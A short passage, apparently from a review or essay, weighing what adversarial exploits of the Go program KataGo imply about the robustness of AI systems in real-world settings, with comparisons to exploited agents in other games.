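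On the other hand, the researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. *Beyond the Board* argues that the difficulty of defending Go programs suggests even greater challenges in more complicated real-world settings. This doesn't necessarily follow, because although real-world systems may face more kinds of attack, their developers can also use defences that the Go experiments ruled out, such as asking a person to check an unusual decision or stopping the system when something looks wrong.

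Trained opponents have also exploited agents in card games, StarCraft and a fighting game, so the basic problem isn't unique to Go. But most of those agents were much weaker relative to people than KataGo is, or had been tested less. If an attacker that a novice could beat defeated a clearly superhuman program in a very different game, that would be much better evidence that failures as severe as KataGo's are common.
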